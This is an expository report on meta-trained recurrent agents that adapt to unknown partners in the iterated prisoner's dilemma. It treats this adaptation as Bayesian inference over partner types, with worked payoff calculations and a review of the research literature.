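# Meta-learned adaptation to partners as Bayesian inference over partner types

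## Repeated dilemmas, unknown partners and agents that adapt from memory

Meta-learned adaptation to partners is a way of building an artificial agent that can interact with unfamiliar partners. A designer trains a neural network with memory against many partners, one after another, and then fixes its parameters. The network still changes its behaviour during an interaction with a new partner. For example, it may start out cautious and settle into cooperating after its partner cooperates.

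On one Bayesian account, such a network behaves roughly as if it assigned each kind of partner a probability equal to its frequency in training, then updated those probabilities after every move. If this is right, the mix of partners in training determines both how skilfully the agent plays and how it responds to a partner that defects for a long time and then begins to cooperate.

### The game

The standard setting for these questions is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, with the agent's own payoff first, come from the Google experiments in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026).

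| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does: 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. The same is true for the partner, so two players who each maximize their own payoff both defect and get 0, although both could have had 1 by cooperating.

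In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds (100 in Weis and colleagues' experiments), and each sees what the other did. Defecting can therefore lower an agent's later payoffs, because the partner may respond by defecting. Whether the partner does so depends on its rule, which the agent does not know.

### Partner types

A partner type is a complete rule for how a partner acts given the history of play. Four simple types are enough for most of what follows. The right-hand columns are for 100 rounds and an agent that knows its partner's type.

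| Type | Rule | Agent's best reply | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Defect throughout | 0 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Defect throughout | 200 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the agent's previous move | Cooperate for 99 rounds, defect in the last | 101 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the agent's first defection, then defects for good | Cooperate for 99 rounds, defect in the last | 101 |

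No fixed plan does well against all four partner types. An agent that always defects collects 2 points in total from tit for tat or grim trigger, and one that always cooperates loses 100 points to a partner that always defects. To do well, the agent has to work out which type it has met while already playing for points.

Game theorists have reasoned in terms of types since John Harsanyi's work of 1967, as Albrecht and Stone recount in their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). The rule inside a type can be arbitrarily complex. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a "blackbox" programme that takes the history of the game and returns a probability for each available action. This definition covers a partner that learns during the game. It also covers one that defects for twenty rounds and then starts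 cooperating, provided the rule includes that change. Albrecht and colleagues also allow the second partner to be described as moving from one simple type to another, and they mention earlier experiments with human players who might change between several simple types.

### Updating on a partner's moves

An agent that reasons about types needs a prior, meaning a probability for each type before it has seen any play. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the play so far:

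P(type | history) = P(type) × L(history | type) ÷ the sum of the same product over all types

The likelihood L(history | type) measures how well a type predicted the partner's actions. It is the product, over all rounds, of the probability the type assigned to the action the partner chose.

Suppose the prior is 40% always defect, 10% always cooperate, 30% tit for tat and 20% grim trigger, and the partner cooperates in round 1.

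| Type | Prior | Probability of cooperating in round 1 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Tit for tat | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Grim trigger | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.60, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The partner's one cooperative move rules out the unconditional defector but leaves the relative odds of the other three types unchanged. As long as the agent keeps cooperating, all three will cooperate too, so the posterior will not change.

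To learn more, the agent has to defect. If it cooperates in round 1, defects in round 2 and cooperates again in round 3, an always-cooperate partner will cooperate in round 3, while tit for tat and grim trigger will both defect. If the agent sees a defection, its posterior becomes 60% tit for tat and 40% grim trigger. It needs one more cooperative move to tell these two apart, since tit for tat returns to cooperation in round 4 and grim trigger never does. Over 100 rounds, the experiment lowers the agent's score by 1 point if the partner plays tit for tat (100 instead of 101) and by 100 points if the partner plays grim trigger (1 instead of 101), so whether to try it depends on the prior.

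Albrecht and colleagues extend a 1993 result of Kalai and Lehrer to show that an agent that updates its beliefs about its partner's type by Bayes' rule will eventually predict the partner correctly, if the partner keeps one type throughout and the prior gives that type positive probability. The agent may still never learn which type its partner is. In one of their examples, the partner cooperates after the agent cooperates but may respond to a defection by defecting forever, with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. Once the permanent defection has begun, the agent can predict every later move but can never be certain of its partner's type, because either type could have produced what it saw.

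The condition about the prior matters more here. Posterior probabilities add up to one over the types on the list, even if the right type is missing. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* points out that an agent therefore cannot tell from its beliefs alone that the list is wrong. An agent with the four-type prior above cannot represent a partner that defects twice and then cooperates regardless of what the agent does. It would rule out three types after the partner's first move and the last one after the third.

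### Meta-training

Meta-training can produce this kind of behaviour without anyone programming Bayes' rule into the agent. It needs a recurrent neural network and a supply of partners. The network's weights are numbers that determine how it processes inputs. Its hidden state is another set of numbers that serves as a running memory, which the network recomputes at every step from the latest input and the previous hidden state.

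The training pool is a set of partners, each with a frequency at which it is drawn. In each episode, the trainer draws one partner, resets the hidden state to its starting value and lets the network and the partner play one complete interaction. In each round, the network takes in the latest moves and its reward, updates the hidden state and chooses an action. After the episode, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that choices that led to a high total reward become more likely. The trainer repeats this for many thousands of episodes.

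The agent's weights change slowly, across episodes, and come to reflect what the partners in the pool have in common. Its hidden state changes from round to round and holds whatever the network has learned about the current partner. After training, the designer freezes the weights, so any difference between the agent's behavior in round 2 and in round 80 must come through the hidden state. Adapting this way, without weight updates, is called in-context adaptation. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the slow process as an "outer loop" that shapes an "inner loop", a learning procedure that continues in the network's activity after the weights are frozen.

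Two groups published the method in this form in November 2016, without applying it to partners or games. (Hochreiter and colleagues had used recurrent networks in the same way in 2001, but for supervised learning, where the network receives the right answer after each step.) In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on two-armed bandits, which are slot machines with two levers and unknown odds of paying out. Training ran for 20,000 episodes, each with 100 pulls on a new machine. With its weights then fixed, the network still found the better lever on new machines. It lost less reward while finding it than two standard hand-designed algorithms did, though more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance, as expected if the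 network adapts using evidence gathered within the episode.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, arrived at much the same design and named it after its two levels, a "fast" learning algorithm and the "slow" one that produces it. They kept the hidden state through several rounds of play on the same problem, calling each round an episode and the whole series a "trial". Their trial corresponds to what this report calls an episode, since it ends when the memory resets.

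Replacing slot machines with partners takes little adjustment. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. They hand-coded three partners, which swerve once the agent has swerved one, two or three times in a row. Each episode was 13 rounds against one of the three, drawn at random. The best strategy is to swerve until the partner does, since the timing reveals which partner it is. The agent should then swerve only as often as that partner requires, and drive straight when it is about to swerve. A plain recurrent network learned this strategy, and so did a network that Zintgraf and colleagues gave an explicit model of its partner.

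### Three claims

The Bayesian account of such agents bundles together three claims, and it helps to keep them apart because the evidence for them differs.

1. The trained agent behaves as if it did Bayesian inference over partner types.
2. The prior in that inference is the training pool, meaning the types the pool contained at the frequencies with which they came up.
3. Whether the agent cooperates again after a partner changes therefore depends on how probable the pool made such a change.

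The words "as if" in the first claim come from Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a theoretical report from DeepMind. The claim concerns what the agent does, so the network need not contain an explicit table of types and their probabilities, although Ortega and colleagues also expect the hidden state to keep track of the quantities that a Bayesian calculation would need. In full, the claim is that training pushes the network towards the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return under the prior, including the reward the agent collects while it is still learning. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) adds that the network must be expressive enough and that the training procedure must be able to find the global optimum. Real training guarantees neither, but on small problems the match can still be very close. Mikulik, Delétang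 and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with exact solutions on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks and found their behaviour almost impossible to tell apart. None of those tasks included a partner, who might react to the agent's behaviour.

The second claim is close to a description of the training procedure. Ortega and colleagues write that the processes which generate the training data become the system's hypotheses after training. Duan and colleagues say that the distribution of training problems reflects the prior they want to distil into the agent. But the second claim could fail even if the first holds, because a network could update sensibly on what it sees and still start from odds that differ from the pool's. This could happen, for instance, if training had too little effect on how the network handles rare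 partners.

The third claim follows if the other two hold, and a small calculation shows how much it can matter. Suppose a pool has equal shares of always defect and tit for tat, and a partner has defected for twenty rounds. An ideal Bayesian with this pool as its prior is certain that the partner is an unconditional defector. If the partner cooperates in round 21, no type in the prior fits, and Bayes' rule gives no answer. Suppose instead that the pool is 50% always defect, 48% tit for tat and 2% partners that defect for twenty rounds and then start tit for tat afresh with a cooperative move. After twenty defections, the posterior is about 96% for always defect and 4% for the partner that reforms. If the partner cooperates in round 21, the 4% rises to 100%, and cooperation is worth resuming. (The jump is this abrupt only because the types never make mistakes.) The two pools differ in one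 partner out of fifty, which a designer might easily leave unrecorded.

Existing experiments show that the pool matters for cooperation, but they do not isolate this reason for it. Weis and colleagues trained agents that spent half their episodes with another learning agent and half with a partner defined by five randomly drawn numbers: its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They gave the agents no label identifying their partners. Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the five-number partners from the pool, or told each agent whom it was playing, the agents ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to how learning agents shape one another during training, which is a different mechanism from a prior over partners that change. The five-number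 partners probably taught the agents little about reform. The five numbers can describe all four types in the table above, but not a partner that defects for twenty rounds and then switches permanently to tit for tat.

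## The best policy against a known distribution of partner types

An agent that knows its partner's type needs only the best reply to that type. If it knows only the prior over types, its best policy is the Bayes-optimal policy, which training is supposed to approach. In small games, one can work out this policy by hand.

### The objective

Take any policy π. A designer draws a partner type θ from the prior P, and the agent plays one episode of T rounds against it, earning r₁ in round 1, r₂ in round 2 and so on. The value of π is its average total over all such episodes:

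value(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) × E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π, θ ]

The expectation E averages over any randomness in the two players' moves. The Bayes-optimal policy is the π that maximizes this sum. Zintgraf and colleagues write the same objective for games with several partners and a changing environment, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

A Bayes-optimal agent may do badly against some partners if it makes up for this against others. Its early rounds count as much as its later ones. Many learning algorithms for games are instead designed to settle eventually on the best joint behaviour, however much reward they lose along the way. *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) compared the two aims in a game where both players receive the same payoff. The average payoff is 10 for coordinating on either of two good combinations, 2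 for a safe combination, and −20 if each player goes for a different good one. Three algorithms designed to find the best outcome did so in virtually all of 30 runs. Two approximately Bayesian learners earned more in total than those three (with later rewards discounted), although one of them settled for the safe combination in 16 of its runs.

### The belief as part of the state

The agent never sees its partner's type, so it has to choose its moves on the basis of the play so far. It doesn't need all of that history. It needs the posterior b, and it needs h, whatever part of the history the partner's next move depends on. For tit for tat and grim trigger, h is just the previous round. (If a grim trigger partner defected in that round, the agent must already have set it off.)

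Suppose the agent is at (h, b) and is considering action a. Its partner will make move c with probability

P(c | h, b) = Σ_θ b(θ) × θ(c | h)

which is the average of the types' predictions, weighted by the belief. Once the agent has seen c, Bayes' rule gives a new belief b′, and the history becomes h′. The most that the agent can expect to earn from (h, b) onwards, V(h, b), then satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

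V(h, b) = max_a Σ_c P(c | h, b) × [ r(a, c) + V(h′, b′) ]

Here r(a, c) is the agent's payoff for the round, and V is 0 after the last round. We solve the equation backwards from the last round, and the maximising action at each (h, b) is the Bayes-optimal move.

Treating the agent's belief about its partner's type as part of the state turns a problem with an unknown partner into one with known probabilities. The agent can't predict its partner's next move for certain, but it can compute how likely each move is and what it would believe after seeing it. Asmuth and Littman (2012) state in *Learning is planning* that Bayes-optimal behaviour in an unknown environment is equivalent to optimal behaviour in a known environment whose states include beliefs.

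The action a enters the equation through the payoff r(a, c) and the history h′. This history affects what the partner does next, and so what the agent can learn from the partner's next moves. The equation includes no separate bonus for learning. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal agent gathers information if and only if it expects the information to raise its later rewards.

In the four-type example from the previous section, the agent could test a cooperative partner by defecting in round 2. It would lose 1 point against tit for tat and 100 against grim trigger, but gain 97 points over 100 rounds against a partner that always cooperates (198 instead of 101). Weighted by the agent's posterior, the test loses about 18 points on average, so it isn't worth making. If the prior gave grim trigger's probability to tit for tat instead, the test would gain about 15 points on average.

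This formulation began with single agents. Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002) defined optimality over a distribution of environments that an agent might encounter, and called states that include the agent's beliefs "hyperstates". Chalkiadakis and Boutilier added beliefs about other players' strategies, including strategies that depend on the history of play. In practice, they and later researchers mostly used a convenient family of priors that treats a partner's behaviour in each situation as unrelated to its behaviour in any other. Hoang and Low's *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (2013) removed that restriction by allowing any prior over any parametric model of the partner. Its main equations cover partners that ignore the past, and it extends them to other partners by adding recent history to the state, as h does above.

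Zintgraf and colleagues call the framework Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning. In their version, partners may adapt within an episode but start each new one with no memory of earlier ones. If a partner kept what it learned from one episode to the next, the objective would have to cover that partner's whole lifetime.

### The opening move

Suppose a partner is a conditional cooperator with probability p and otherwise always defects. The agent knows p and will play T rounds (at least three) with the same payoffs as before. Should it cooperate in the first round?

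If the conditional cooperator plays tit for tat, the partner's first move reveals its type, so the agent knows that type from round 2 onward.

If the agent opens with cooperation, it earns T + 1 against tit for tat (1 point in each of the first T − 1 rounds and 2 in the last). Against an always-defector it loses 1 point and then defects for the rest of the episode. Its expected total is

p(T + 1) − (1 − p)

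If the agent opens with defection against tit for tat, it earns 2 points in round 1. The partner will copy that defection in round 2, so the agent should cooperate in that round, losing 1 point, and then keep cooperating for 1 point per round until it defects in the last round for 2 points. Its total is 2 − 1 + (T − 3) + 2 = T, and no other continuation does better. Against an always-defector the agent gets 0, so its expected total is pT.

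The difference between the two is 2p − 1, so opening with cooperation is better when p is above 1/2, however long the game is. Opening with cooperation against an always-defector loses exactly 1 point, and so does opening with defection against tit for tat and then having to make up for it.

Now let the conditional cooperator play grim trigger. Opening with cooperation has the same expected total as before. But an agent that opens with defection gets 2 points from a grim trigger partner and nothing afterwards, so its expected total is only 2p. The difference is

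p(T + 1) − (1 − p) − 2p = pT − 1

and opening with cooperation pays when p is above 1/T. With 100 rounds, the threshold is 1%.

The table shows the expected totals for 100 rounds when 20% of partners are conditional cooperators.

| Conditional cooperators play | Agent opens with cooperation | Agent opens with defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| Grim trigger | 19.4 | 0.4 |

How partner types respond to a defection matters as much as how common they are. Both rows have the same share of cooperators, and the agent learns the same thing in round 1. But the Bayes-optimal agent defects first in one case and cooperates first in the other, because the two types respond differently to a defection.

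Even a few unforgiving partners can change the agent's best opening move. Suppose that 10% of the conditional cooperators play grim trigger and the other 90% play tit for tat, again over 100 rounds. If the agent opens with defection and sees its partner cooperate, its best continuation is to cooperate in rounds 2 and 3 and see whether the partner resumes cooperating. It ends with 100 points if the partner plays tit for tat and 0 if it plays grim trigger, or 90 on average. Opening with defection is then worth 90p, against 102p − 1 for opening with cooperation, so the threshold for opening with cooperation drops from 1/2 to 1/12. To predict how a Bayes-optimal agent would open, a designer therefore needs to know which conditional cooperators are in the training pool as well as their overall share.

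### Three policies that are easy to mistake for it

An agent can have a correct posterior and still not act on it in the Bayes-optimal way. In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) built a poker program that inferred its opponent's strategy. They considered the Bayes-optimal choice, which is a best response to the whole posterior, as well as best responses to the single most probable strategy and to one strategy sampled from the posterior. Another option is a policy that does well on average but ignores the partner's moves, which Zintgraf and colleagues used as a baseline.

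The table gives the expected total for each of these policies in the 100-round game above. The top row is for an agent that already knows its partner's type, and no policy without that knowledge can beat it on average.

| Policy | Grim trigger, p = 20% | Tit for tat, p = 20% | Grim trigger, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the type in advance | 20.2 | 20.2 | 60.6 |
| Bayes-optimal | 19.4 | 20.0 | 60.2 |
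| Best response to the most probable type | 0.4 | 20.0 | 60.2 |
| Best response to a sampled type | 4.2 | 19.9 | 36.6 |
| Best fixed sequence of moves | 0.4 | 0.4 | 21.0 |

Responding to the most probable type ignores how much the agent loses if the guess is wrong. With 20% grim trigger partners, the most probable type is the always-defector, so the agent defects in round 1. The partner's first move reveals its type, but by then a grim trigger partner will defect for the rest of the game. Defecting first therefore loses 99 points against one partner in five and saves 1 point against each of the other four. Southey and colleagues add that if the posterior has several peaks, the best response to any one of them may be poor overall, and that an agent that keeps playing the same response may never see how its opponent would react to anything else.

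Sampling avoids some of this because any type with positive probability can be drawn, and Southey and colleagues considered it potentially more robust for that reason. In the example, the agent treats its partner as a conditional cooperator in 20% of episodes and as an always-defector in the rest. This loses almost nothing against tit for tat, where the agent can repair a bad opening by giving up 1 point, but it loses most of the possible gain against grim trigger. The general reason, according to Zintgraf and colleagues, is that a policy given only a sample cannot take the agent's uncertainty into account.

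The fixed sequence is the best list of 100 moves chosen in advance. It maximises the same average as the Bayes-optimal policy, but over a much smaller set of policies, because it cannot respond to anything the partner does. At p = 60% it cooperates for 99 rounds even with partners that have defected every time.

Planning for an average partner, another shortcut, performed worse than approximately Bayes-optimal planning in Hoang and Low's simulation of two cars approaching an intersection. The other driver's acceleration, braking, reaction time and imperfection were unknown but lay within known ranges. One version of the car assumed the middle of each range, another knew the true values, and a third planned approximately Bayes-optimally. The third version's performance was about halfway between those of the other two. Hoang and Low attributed its remaining shortfall mainly to an initial period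 of slow driving, while the car was still learning about the other driver.

Even the best response to the whole posterior is Bayes-optimal only if the agent plans far enough ahead. The poker program computed its response one hand at a time, so it ignored how what it might learn from one hand could help in later ones. An agent that planned one round at a time in the prisoner's dilemma would never cooperate, whatever its beliefs, because defection always earns more within the round.

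### Why exact solutions stop at small games

The opening-move problem is easy because its types never make mistakes and the first round reveals which type the agent has met. If partners sometimes make mistakes, every history can leave the agent with a different belief. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so 100 rounds have about 10⁶⁰ possible histories. Duff notes that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

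Hoang and Low's exact method becomes impractical much sooner, because it compares complete plans, each of which specifies a reply to every sequence of moves the partner might make. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has two plans, cooperate or defect. A two-round plan needs a first move and a reply to each of the partner's two possible moves, which makes 8 plans. Three rounds give 128, four give 32,768 and five give more than 2 billion. Hoang and Low therefore keep only the plans that are best at a sample of beliefs the agent might reach, which gives an approximate solution in polynomial time.

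Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call the general optimal learning problem intractable but note that optimal strategies for bandit problems, such as choosing which slot machine lever to pull, can be computed relatively efficiently using the Gittins index. The index works because a lever doesn't change unless someone pulls it. Partners don't have this property, since one defection against grim trigger changes the payoff from cooperating for the rest of the game.

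### Planning with an explicit list of types

An agent can avoid this problem by approximately solving the Bellman equation during play, only for its current situation. *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, by Schwartz and Kurniawati, applies this approach to games in which the agent sees neither the full state of the game nor its partner's actions. Their algorithm, BAPOSGMCP, requires the designer to supply a list of partner policies, a prior over the list and a simulator of the game.

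Before each move, the algorithm simulates many continuations of the game. For each one, it samples a partner policy, a game state and a partner history from its current belief, then plays forward with the partner following that policy. It groups the results by what the agent would have observed, so it cannot tailor a move to a partner type that the agent would not yet have identified. Each simulation uses one sampled type, but the agent averages over many simulations before choosing a move, rather than responding to a single sample. It makes the move that the simulations tried most often, then updates its belief after the real observation. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) gives a value equation for this kind of problem, in which the belief covers the state, the partner's policy and the partner's history together.

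Schwartz and Kurniawati tested the algorithm on four kinds of grid-world game, the largest with about 10¹⁴ states. It generally did better when it simulated more continuations per move. In a driving game and a pursuit game, its score approached that of a baseline that was given the partner's policy and used the best reply on the list. They take this as a sign that the algorithm was converging on Bayes-optimal performance. That is reasonable, but the result also suggests that having to infer the partner's type lowered the score only slightly in those two games. In a foraging game, the algorithm never identified its partner's policy but still predicted the partner's actions fairly well. All the partners came from the designer's list, and Schwartz and Kurniawati left partners from outside it to future work.

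With a planner of this kind, the prior is an explicit input that the designer can inspect and change between games. Schwartz and Kurniawati considered training a policy against the mixture of partners to guide the search, but decided against it because they would have had to train a new policy whenever the prior changed. A meta-trained agent does most of its computation in advance and needs no list of types after training, but its designer can't inspect or change the prior as easily.

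## Why training should produce a Bayes-optimal policy

Nobody gives a meta-trained agent a prior, a list of partner types or a Bellman equation to solve. The argument that it should end up with the Bayes-optimal policy anyway has five premises:

1. Drawing a partner and then playing an episode with it generates data from a Bayesian mixture over the partner types in the pool.
2. The Bayes-optimal predictor or policy for this mixture gets the best possible score on the training objective.
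3. The network has memory.
4. Some setting of the network's weights produces the Bayes-optimal behaviour.
5. Training finds such a setting.

Ortega and colleagues set out the theory for any hidden task, such as a partner's type, but each of its premises can fail.

### Training data as a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a trainer runs 1,000 episodes with the pool from the earlier example: 40% always defect, 10% always cooperate, 30% play tit for tat and 20% play grim trigger. The partner opens with cooperation in about 600 episodes. About 100 of those partners always cooperate, 300 play tit for tat and 200 play grim trigger, or 17%, 50% and 33%. Grouping the episodes by what has happened so far therefore gives the same posterior that Bayes' rule gave after one cooperative move, without the trainer using the rule.

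The network can't see its partner's type, so it has to respond to a cooperative opening in the same way in all 600 episodes, and its results average over that mix. The same holds after any longer history. If θ(x) is the probability that type θ produces the sequence of moves x, the pool as a whole produces x with probability

ξ(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) × θ(x)

(If the partner reacts to the agent, θ(x) also depends on the agent's moves.) The probability of the partner's next move, given the moves so far, is therefore the average of the types' predictions, each weighted by that type's posterior probability. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule".

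This premise holds only if the pool of partners is fixed. If some partners also learn during training, as half of them did for Weis and colleagues' agents, the mixture changes and no single prior describes it. Ortega and colleagues suggest drawing difficult partners more often to make agents more cautious, but this also changes the mixture, so the agent trains on a different prior from the one the designer first wrote down.

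### Why the agent's own moves are not evidence

The record of an episode contains the agent's moves as well as the partner's. Under a policy π, a complete record with agent moves a₁, a₂, … and partner moves c₁, c₂, … has probability

Σ_θ P(θ) × Π_t π(a_t | past) × θ(c_t | past)

The agent chooses its actions without seeing its partner's type, so the terms for its policy are the same for every θ and cancel in the posterior. The agent can learn about its partner from how the partner reacts to a defection, but not from its own choice to defect.

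The terms don't cancel if the network learns by copying an expert who knows the partner's type. Suppose half the partners always cooperate and half play grim trigger. The expert defects against the unconditional cooperators and cooperates with the grim trigger partners until the last round. The network learns to predict the expert's moves and then plays by sampling from its predictions, so it cooperates in the first round with probability one half. If it cooperates and treats that move as the expert's, it assigns probability one to grim trigger, although the correct probability is still one half. It then cooperates until the last round and earns 101 points from an unconditional cooperator instead of a possible 200.

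Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and a model that has learned from an expert who knows where the prize is. The model opens a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The two ways of updating after an action a and an observation c are

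treating a as evidence: P(θ | a, c) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(c | θ, a)

treating a as the agent's own choice: P(θ | do(a), c) ∝ P(θ) × P(c | θ, a)

where do(a) marks an action that the agent set itself. The second formula drops P(a | θ), the probability that an expert facing θ would have chosen a.

They tried both formulas on a slot machine with five levers. One lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time. With the first formula, the imitator tended to repeat its early choices, and it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three 20-round runs shown in the paper. With the second, it explored more and found the best lever in all three.

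An agent that learns by reinforcement from its own play gets the second formula automatically. An imitator can get it if the network makes its own moves during training and the expert shows what it would have done at each point. Even then, the imitator only samples a type from the posterior and plays the expert's reply to that type. In the earlier grim trigger example, this policy did much worse than the Bayes-optimal one.

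This argument assumes that, given its type and the history, the partner chooses independently of the agent's current move. That holds for hand-coded partners in a fixed pool, but not for a partner that runs a copy of the agent's own program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so they can treat their own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. Such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma where the standard game-theoretic solution is to defect.

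### Why the Bayesian answer scores best

The proof is simplest for a network that only predicts its partner's moves. Its score is the log loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to what the partner actually did. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, compare an arbitrary predictor ρ with the mixture ξ on sequences that the pool produces. On average, ρ's extra loss is

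E_ξ[ −log ρ(x) + log ξ(x) ] = E_ξ[ log( ξ(x) / ρ(x) ) ] = D_KL(ξ‖ρ) ≥ 0

The quantity D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. To see that it can't be negative, use the fact that log y ≤ y − 1 for any positive y, with equality only at y = 1. Then

E_ξ[ log( ρ(x) / ξ(x) ) ] ≤ E_ξ[ ρ(x) / ξ(x) − 1 ] = Σ_x ρ(x) − 1 ≤ 0

where the sum runs over the sequences the pool can produce. Flipping the sign gives the result. The extra loss is zero only if ρ(x) = ξ(x) for every one of those sequences, so the mixture's own predictor is the unique best one.

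In the four-type pool, 60% of partners cooperate in round 1. Predicting cooperation with probability 60% gives an average log loss of 0.67 (using natural logarithms), while predicting 50% gives 0.69 and predicting 90% gives 0.98. The network minimizes its average loss by predicting the pool's actual frequencies, and after each history the relevant frequencies are those given by the posterior over partner types.

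Genewein and colleagues also bound the predictor's extra loss from not knowing its partner's type. Since ξ(x) is at least P(θ) × θ(x), its total loss over an episode exceeds that of a predictor that knew the type by at most log(1/P(θ)). For a type that makes up 2% of the pool, this is about 3.9, however long the episode. There is no such bound for a type outside the pool.

Premise 2 needs no separate proof for an agent that plays for points. The trainer maximizes the average return over sampled partners, which is an estimate of value(π) from the previous section. The policy that maximizes value(π) is Bayes-optimal by definition.

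But maximizing reward doesn't determine a policy as fully as minimizing log loss determines predictions. Several policies can share the highest average return. For example, if exactly half the partners play tit for tat and the rest always defect, cooperating and defecting on the first move can earn the same. Practical training objectives also differ slightly from the average return. Mikulik and colleagues, for example, discounted later rewards and added a small term that depended on how random the agent's choices were. Maximizing an average also ignores how much results vary between partners. Ortega and colleagues warn that this makes a strategy brittle if the designer is uncertain about their model of the world, so they would want an agent trained on an imperfect simulator to explore cautiously.

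### Memory and capacity

Genewein and colleagues prove that a model without memory can't in general match the mixture's predictions, however large the model is. Such a model can make a different prediction for each round but can't use the earlier moves. If one partner type cooperates 90% of the time and another 20%, then after enough rounds the mixture's prediction approaches 0.9 in episodes with the first type and 0.2 in episodes with the second. A memoryless model has to make the same prediction for round 50 in both kinds of episode, so its prediction can't be close to both 0.9 and 0.2. The best fixed sequence of moves in the previous section had the same limitation.

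A limited memory may not be enough either. Genewein and colleagues extend their argument to models that see any fixed number of recent steps, though they expect longer windows to give much better approximations. Mikulik and colleagues tested such networks on their prediction and bandit tasks. Short windows made performance much worse. On some tasks, a window as long as the whole episode almost restored performance, and on others the benefit of a longer window levelled off. A recurrent network therefore has some memory, but it may not retain enough of the right information.

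How much the network must remember depends on the partners. With the five-number partners in Weis and colleagues' pool, if the trainer draws the five numbers independently, the agent needs to remember only eight counts (how often the partner cooperated and how often it defected after each of the four possible outcomes of a round), the latest outcome and the number of rounds left. Many different histories agree on all of these, so the network can treat them alike.

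A partner with a more complicated rule may not allow such a summary. Ortega and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the number of histories a network has to keep apart grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Premise 4 then fails for any network of practical size. Whether the premise holds is hard to check in advance because, as Mikulik and colleagues note, nobody knows how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely. They chose their network sizes by trial. A layer of 3 units would have been enough in principle for their prediction tasks, but networks that small trained slowly and erratically, so they used 32.

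### Does training get there?

Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best solution. Finding it is harder in reinforcement learning than in prediction, because no one can show the network the optimal moves. The trainer has to estimate how good each move is under the current policy while also improving that policy. In their version, the agent starts by acting almost at random and gradually becomes more decisive.

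Mikulik and colleagues tested this premise on small problems by comparing trained networks with exact solutions. In the ten prediction tasks, a hidden parameter generated a sequence of observations, and the network gave a probability for each one before seeing it. Three tasks used biased coins, three used three-sided dice, and the other four used exponential or Gaussian distributions. The four reinforcement learning tasks were two-lever bandits, half with win-or-lose payouts and half with Gaussian payouts. Every episode had 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits.

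To match the exact solution, a network had to get both the prior and the updating right. If the trainer draws coins with every bias equally likely, the best prediction of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the trainer draws the probability of heads from a Beta(1, 5) distribution, as Mikulik and colleagues did, most coins are biased towards tails and the best prediction is (h + 1)/(n + 6). After three heads in a row, the first formula gives 80% and the second 44%.

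Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights and compared each with the exact solution over 500 episodes. For prediction tasks, they measured the divergence between the network's probabilities and the exact ones at every step. For bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be optimal. The ten runs differed early in training and learned different parts of the episode at different times, but all converged on behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact solution.

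This is strong evidence for premises 4 and 5 on problems of this size. A partner that cooperates with a fixed, unknown probability would pose the same prediction problem as a biased coin. Partners that react are harder to predict, and Mikulik and colleagues say that in more complex cases the network may be unable to represent the optimum, or training may not reach it.

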